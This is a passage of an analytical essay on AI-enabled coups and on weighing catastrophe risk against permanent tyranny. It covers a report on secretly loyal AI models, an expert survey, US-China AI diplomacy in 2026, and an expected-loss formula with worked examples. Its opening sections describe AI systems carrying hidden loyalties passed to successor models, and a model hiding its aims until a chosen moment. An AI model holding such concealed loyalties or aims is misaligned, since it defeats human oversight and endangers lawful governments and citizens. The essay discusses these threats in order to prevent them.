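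AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some robots obey it. Human soldiers might have refused, and civil servants might have gone on strike, but a ruler with enough loyal machines could replace both.

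The loyalty might also be secret. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the programming could tell them to hide a loyalty to him in the next model. That model could pass it on to its successors, and eventually to the systems that control an army. Perhaps no other human would know. Researchers have already shown on a small scale that a model can hide its aims until a chosen moment.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. They might use it to develop new weapons, hack into the army's robots or find weak points in the constitution. They might not need to control most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

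Forethought considers the danger serious with several projects but much greater with one. Learning to control AI perfectly wouldn't remove the danger, because a usurper would want that control. Secret loyalties also make capture quicker than in Stalin's case. A faction could put one loyalty into a model that did thousands of jobs, instead of spending many years filling an agency with supporters.

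To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to train their models to refuse to help with coups or to hide loyalties in other models. They also want independent groups to search models, training data and code for existing hidden loyalties. They say security systems should restrict senior executives as well as thieves, and several independent bodies should have access to the best models.

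Governments should write these rules into contracts and laws, and buy military AI from several suppliers. No single person should command enough of it to take over the country. Governments should also avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

Buying robots from several suppliers would prevent a single hidden loyalty from controlling them all. But the remaining forces would have to intervene, and soldiers in past coups have often waited to see who was winning. Somebody would therefore have to decide in advance what the other robots should do, without giving them instructions that could lead them to attack a lawful government. Limiting access to a model to a few people protects it from thieves, but more people need access to keep it from a disloyal boss.

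The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that one person can't easily remove all of them and that fewer leaders will be tempted if they never get a clear opportunity. At present, no leader can be sure of winning, so each has a reason to support rules that would stop the others.

### Racing or concentration

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how specialists compare the dangers of racing and of concentrated power. It reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts rated the severity of 24 AI risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 to 5.

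Competitive racing scored 3.49 and power centralisation 3.47. The experts estimated that, without new measures by governments and companies, racing had about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 and centralisation about an 18 per cent chance. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the experts in effect rated the two dangers equally.

The ratings differed more when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures. The chance of a catastrophe from racing then fell to 7 per cent, but the chance of one from centralisation fell only to 11 per cent. One expert explained that the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to keep its benefits, which makes the concentration hard to reverse.

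This fits Hadshar and Davidson's guess that governments can manage a race more easily than they can restrain a single powerful project, but only weakly supports it. The survey defined centralisation as the concentration of power and wealth among those who own or control AI, so many experts may have been thinking of large companies and inequality. It also didn't specify the new measures, so experts may have imagined different ones. A million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

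### Government moves since September 2026

Governments have so far done much less than any of these designs would require. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI around the time of President Xi's visit to Washington in September. On 25 September the White House announced that the talks would continue and the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

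In a speech on 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. If an important data centre failed and its owners suspected sabotage, a quick conversation through an incident channel might prevent retaliation. But the channel does not let either side check whether the other is telling the truth, and neither has agreed to limit its training of AI.

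The competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

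After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He added that the agreement would not affect the competition between their countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

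The new understanding covers more, but it is unclear what it requires. It might require a commander to approve each strike, or it might let a commander approve a whole operation and leave software to choose the targets. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

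Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that AI was close to a turning point and that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester" pact in 2027. According to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the pact would aim to ensure that people can intervene when AI systems go wrong and that independent experts can evaluate models. Developers would have to report risks and incidents, and governments would encourage beneficial uses and limit misuse. The plan would not stop AI development, and it is still only a British proposal.

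Burnham would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting, describes an American administration that resists international regulation. When Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December, he will probably begin private talks rather than make any substantial move. A senior figure familiar with the plan compared it to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could share testing methods and report incidents among its members, but it could not bind American or Chinese developers unless their governments joined.

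## Weighing the risk of catastrophe against the risk of lasting tyranny

Anyone who proposes a central power, whether a world inspectorate or a single AI project, asks people to accept some risk of tyranny in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe. Supporters and critics often fail to address each other's arguments because they don't say how likely they think each outcome is or how bad it would be. A short formula can show which of these judgments they disagree on, though not whose are right.

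### A simple model

Let d be the yearly chance that a dangerous technology devastates civilisation if there is no central power, and e the yearly chance if there is one. Let c be the yearly chance that somebody captures the central power, and r the share of captures that prove permanent. Let b be the ratio of how bad permanent tyranny is to how bad devastation is, so that b is 2 if tyranny is twice as bad.

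The chance of getting through one year without devastation is 1 − d, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − d)^T. Without a central power, the expected loss over T years is therefore:

1 − (1 − d)^T

With a central power, it is:

[1 − (1 − e)^T] + b × r × [1 − (1 − c)^T]

The last bracket is the chance that somebody captures the central power at least once. Multiplying it by r gives the chance of permanent tyranny. Multiplying that chance by b puts tyranny on the same scale as devastation, so a loss of 18 per cent is as bad as an 18 per cent chance of devastation.

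Suppose, using invented figures, that d is 0.2 per cent, e is 0.05 per cent, r is 0.3, b is 0.8 and T is 100 years. The loss without a central power is 18.1 per cent. A central power reduces the chance of devastation to 4.9 per cent but adds the risk of capture. If c is 0.5 per cent, the chance of a capture within the century is 39 per cent and the chance of a permanent one is 12 per cent. Weighted by b, this adds 9.5 points, for a total loss of 14.3 per cent. If c is 1 per cent, the total loss is 20.1 per cent.

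So, all else equal, the central power is the better choice if somebody captures it about once in 200 years, but the worse choice if that happens about once in 100. The two options are equal when c is about 0.8 per cent. Nobody could measure c that precisely, because no such institution has existed for even one century.

The other inputs matter just as much. This table shows the value at which the two options become equal when only one input changes.

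| Input | Value in the example | Break-even if c is 0.5% | Break-even if c is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (yearly chance of devastation without a central power) | 0.2% | 0.155% | 0.224% |
| r (share of captures that are permanent) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| b (badness of permanent tyranny) | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.70 |

The central power is better if d is above the break-even value, or if r or b is below it.

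The invented d is close to published estimates. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites three for roughly the coming century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 6, Bostrom at more than 1 in 4, and the astronomer Martin Rees at 1 in 2. Suppose a central power removes three-quarters of the risk and c is 1 per cent. With Ord's figure, the central power is worse (19.7 per cent against 16.7 without it), and with Bostrom's it is better (22.1 against 25). But none of these estimates really measures d. Ord and Bostrom estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent tyranny and excludes any disaster from which people recover, while Rees estimated the chance of collapse or extinction.

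The risk of tyranny in the example is higher than Caplan's estimate. For a single world state, he guesses 25 per cent over a thousand years, which is under 3 per cent a century.

Very small probability estimates deserve particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a panel concludes that its safeguards reduce the chance of capture to one in a million. If there is one chance in a thousand that the panel is mistaken, and the chance of capture in that case is 1 per cent, the overall chance is about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible mistake.

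### What each response changes

A central power lowers the yearly chance of devastation from d to e but introduces c. Restraint that needs little enforcement lowers d without creating a power that could be captured, so it doesn't have to reduce d by nearly as much. In the example, cutting d by less than a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.155 per cent, is as good as a central power that cuts it by three-quarters and has a c of 0.5 per cent. Cremer and Kemp think people give up on bans too easily. They cite the 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. But a ban that needs inspectors everywhere reintroduces c.

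Widely shared defences also lower d. Several rival powers mainly lower c and r, because a captured government with strong neighbours may be defeated in war or see its most useful citizens leave for those neighbours. But rivals can raise d by racing one another or having more accidents.

Accountability lowers c and r for an existing central power, but overseers may slow it down and so raise e. If overseers halve c from 1 to 0.5 per cent, they are worth having as long as e stays below about 0.11 per cent, which is more than twice its original value. But if e rose above 0.09 per cent, building a central power in the first place would not be justified, even with these overseers.

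The assumption that e is smaller than d also needs evidence. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. They also describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to reassert their authority. Badly run governments may take more powers and also handle disasters worse, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths. Still, a government with more power won't necessarily make people safer.

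### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds the losses from devastation and tyranny as if one world could suffer both in full. This makes little difference here. If the two are independent and a world that suffers both counts only as devastated, the loss when c is 1 per cent falls from 20.1 to 19.4 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the formula allows for only one capture. If people overthrow the captors and restore the central power, somebody can capture it again. With a 0.3 per cent chance of permanent capture every year (r times c), the loss rises from 20.1 to 25.6 per cent. The error grows with time. Over 1,000 years the original formula favours the central power even when c is 1 per cent, with a loss of 63 per cent against 86, but only because it caps the chance of permanent tyranny at 30 per cent. It also treats temporary tyranny as harmless, though the Nazis killed millions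 of people in twelve years.

Building a central power may provoke a race, which would raise the danger before the power can reduce it. Suppose the yearly chance of devastation is 1 per cent during ten years of construction and 0.05 per cent afterwards. With c at 0.5 per cent, the loss rises from 14.3 to 23 per cent, and the central power is no longer worthwhile.

Correcting other omissions strengthens the case for central power. The formula assumes that permanent tyranny can't happen without a central power, but a single country might conquer the rest. If the chance of this is 5 per cent in a century, the loss without a central power rises to 22.1 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent with one. Bostrom similarly argues that building a well-intentioned surveillance system in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more dangerous one that would otherwise be built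 during a crisis. He adds that even a net increase in that risk might be worth accepting.

The yearly risk may also change. In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is roughly that the risk is unusually high now but will later fall. Suppose d falls to zero after 30 years. The loss without a central power is then only 5.8 per cent. With a central power that has a c of 0.5 per cent and lasts the whole century, the loss is 11 per cent, because somebody can still capture it after the danger has passed. If it dissolves after 30 years, the loss is 4.8 per cent. An expiry date can therefore make the central power worth having, provided somebody can enforce it.

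### How bad permanent tyranny would be

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) treats permanent tyranny as the same general kind of catastrophe as extinction. In both cases, humanity loses its potential because it can no longer escape "a bad set of futures". Humanity might die out, survive without civilisation or any way to rebuild it, or be trapped in an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

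*Dystopia*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. A captured world government would be an "enforced" dystopia, which only some people want. An "undesired" dystopia is one that nobody wants, but people might be unable to escape it if, for example, competition forced everyone to keep doing something they hated. A "desired" dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want, perhaps because they share a disastrous ideology.

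Permanent dystopias don't always need a central power, which complicates the model. Competition could produce one under pluralism. Restraint could too, since Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world that completely renounces further technological progress. Cremer and Kemp object to treating stagnation this way. They say that under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology are both existential catastrophes. They doubt many people would see these as equally bad. Anyone who shares their doubt should not add a penalty for tyranny to a ban that people freely keep.

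The right value of b depends heavily on whose lives count. Suppose devastation kills 15 per cent of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold, and permanent tyranny takes away 12 per cent of the value of everybody's remaining life. If only people alive today count, and their remaining lives are equally valuable, b is 12 divided by 15, or 0.8. Now suppose future people count too, and the tyranny rules 8 billion people for 1,000 years. It destroys the equivalent of 960 billion years of life. Devastation that kills 1.2 billion people, with an average of 40 years left to live, destroys 48 billion years. If the survivors recover fully, b is 20. The central power in the example would then be worthwhile only if somebody captured it less often than about once in 4,500 years.

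The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison, recounted in the New York Review of Books, between three possibilities: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everybody. He guessed that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1 per cent would also destroy humanity's whole future. By the same reasoning, a permanent tyranny may be much worse than a disaster from which people recover.

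If the catastrophe is extinction, b is above 1 only if life under the tyranny is worse than no life. In 1958 Bertrand Russell, who had once wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, argued that Communist rule over the whole world would be better than the end of the human race. The American philosopher Sidney Hook replied that survival did not justify every sacrifice. Russell's side is stronger if tyrannies soften over time, as he expected, but that argument doesn't apply to a permanent tyranny. However, people in very oppressive countries usually want to go on living, which suggests that even a harsh tyranny may leave lives with some value.

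People also disagree about whether it is good to create happy lives. Someone who thinks it is may prefer a mediocre permanent tyranny to extinction, because trillions of tolerable lives would have great total value. Someone who thinks it is bad to create miserable people but not good to create happy ones may prefer extinction to a tyranny that keeps producing misery. Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, argues that Ord plays down such differences in that book, and that people who hold this asymmetrical view may see less reason to prevent the collapse of civilisation.

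The value of b also depends on the kind of tyranny. If a permanent ruler kept everyone healthy and cheerful, b might be close to zero for someone who cares only about happiness, but not for someone who agrees with Pettit that people are unfree whenever a master could interfere with them.

### The value of keeping options open

One way to act without settling these questions is to avoid irreversible choices. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then take its time over a "Long Reflection" about what kind of future it wants. This idea counts against both extinction and a central power that nobody could remove, because either would leave fewer options open than even a terrible disaster from which humanity could recover.

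Waiting before deciding whether to build a central power can substantially reduce the average loss. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe (d is zero) or dangerous (d is 0.4 per cent), and people will learn which in ten years. A central power would cut the danger by three-quarters, but it has a c of 1 per cent and cannot be dismantled. Never building it gives an average loss of 16.5 per cent over the century, and building it now gives 20 per cent. Waiting ten years and building it only if the world is dangerous gives 13.2 per cent.

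That result depends on getting the information in time. If people learn that the world is dangerous only when somebody publishes a recipe for mass destruction, they may have only hours to respond, as Bostrom fears. In that case, they might do better to prepare reversible parts of the system in advance, such as laboratory inspections and tracking of dangerous materials.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that keeping options open can avoid questions of value. Nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia, so people have to decide what counts as one before the Long Reflection begins. Ord also asks humanity to protect its potential before it has worked out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost everyone would reject some futures, such as a nuclear winter. In other cases, a measure that protects one person's future may close off another's. For example, a permanent halt to some technology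 might seem safe to a farmer but confining to somebody who hopes to cure ageing.

### Who sets the weights

Somebody still has to choose a value for b and decide how much risk of capture is acceptable. Cremer and Kemp mainly object to a small, unusual group doing this for everyone. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and that the distant future usually matters most. Most people probably don't hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

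They also note that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a few very rich donors provide much of its money. In a post accompanying *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish the paper and whether it would cost them funding. This is only her account, but funding pressure of that kind could keep unpopular values of b from being considered.

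*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* had already raised the same objection about scientists in 2000, when discussing the risk that a physics experiment might destroy the world. The people who run an experiment choose which scientists to consult, and those scientists' personal standards then determine how much risk everyone else has to bear.

Large numbers make the choice of values even more important. Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's calculation that, if there is a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ people living in the future, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. When the stakes are this large, a tiny change in a guessed probability could justify either building a world surveillance system or refusing ever to build one.

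They use Bostrom's vulnerable world paper as their main example of where such reasoning can lead. They write that it "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance and call this his "preferred solution". *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) similarly describes Bostrom's paper as a dramatic sign of where an "uncritical embrace" of security thinking may lead.

Bostrom's defenders reply that these critics have misread him, since he neither asserts the hypothesis nor claims that the case for surveillance outweighs the case against it. Maxwell Tabarrok faced the same complaint in the discussion of his essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. He admitted that some of his language was sloppy but still thought even Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong.

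Cremer and Kemp anticipated this reply. They point out that Bostrom published in a policy journal, with a box headed "Policy Implications", and promoted the idea in a TED talk and a popular article. Readers in government might therefore take it as advice. Even so, the box only says what civilisation "would need" to handle every invention of a certain kind, and the measures it suggests for biology are modest. The defenders are right about what Bostrom wrote, but he spends only a few sentences on the dangers of a system he describes in great detail, and an official who wanted such a system could easily quote the description without the warnings. This is a fair criticism of the paper's emphasis, even if Bostrom doesn't favour surveillance.

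Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to discuss proposals in deliberative assemblies and approve them before governments act. They argue that diverse groups solve hard problems better than similar experts do, and that voters will restrain extreme measures because they would bear the consequences. Some of their evidence is encouraging, such as the substantial new policies that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended. They also say that surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons, but most people in Sagan and Valentino's survey approved of using them on a foreign city. Those respondents had not deliberated together, so an assembly might decide differently, but the survey suggests that voters may care much less about risks to people who have no vote.

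An assembly is better suited to choosing b than to estimating c or d. Members can properly decide how much they dislike tyranny, but the chance that somebody will build a pathogen doesn't depend on what they want. They would need experts to make the estimates, which would again give experts some influence over the answer. In *The precipice*, Ord defends stating such estimates as numbers on the grounds that other people can then see and correct them. Cremer and Kemp worry that numbers make personal guesses look scientific. An assembly could deal with both concerns by asking several groups of experts for separate estimates and checking whether its decision changes. In the worked example, the decision would change if one group put c at 0.5 per cent and another put it at 1 per cent.
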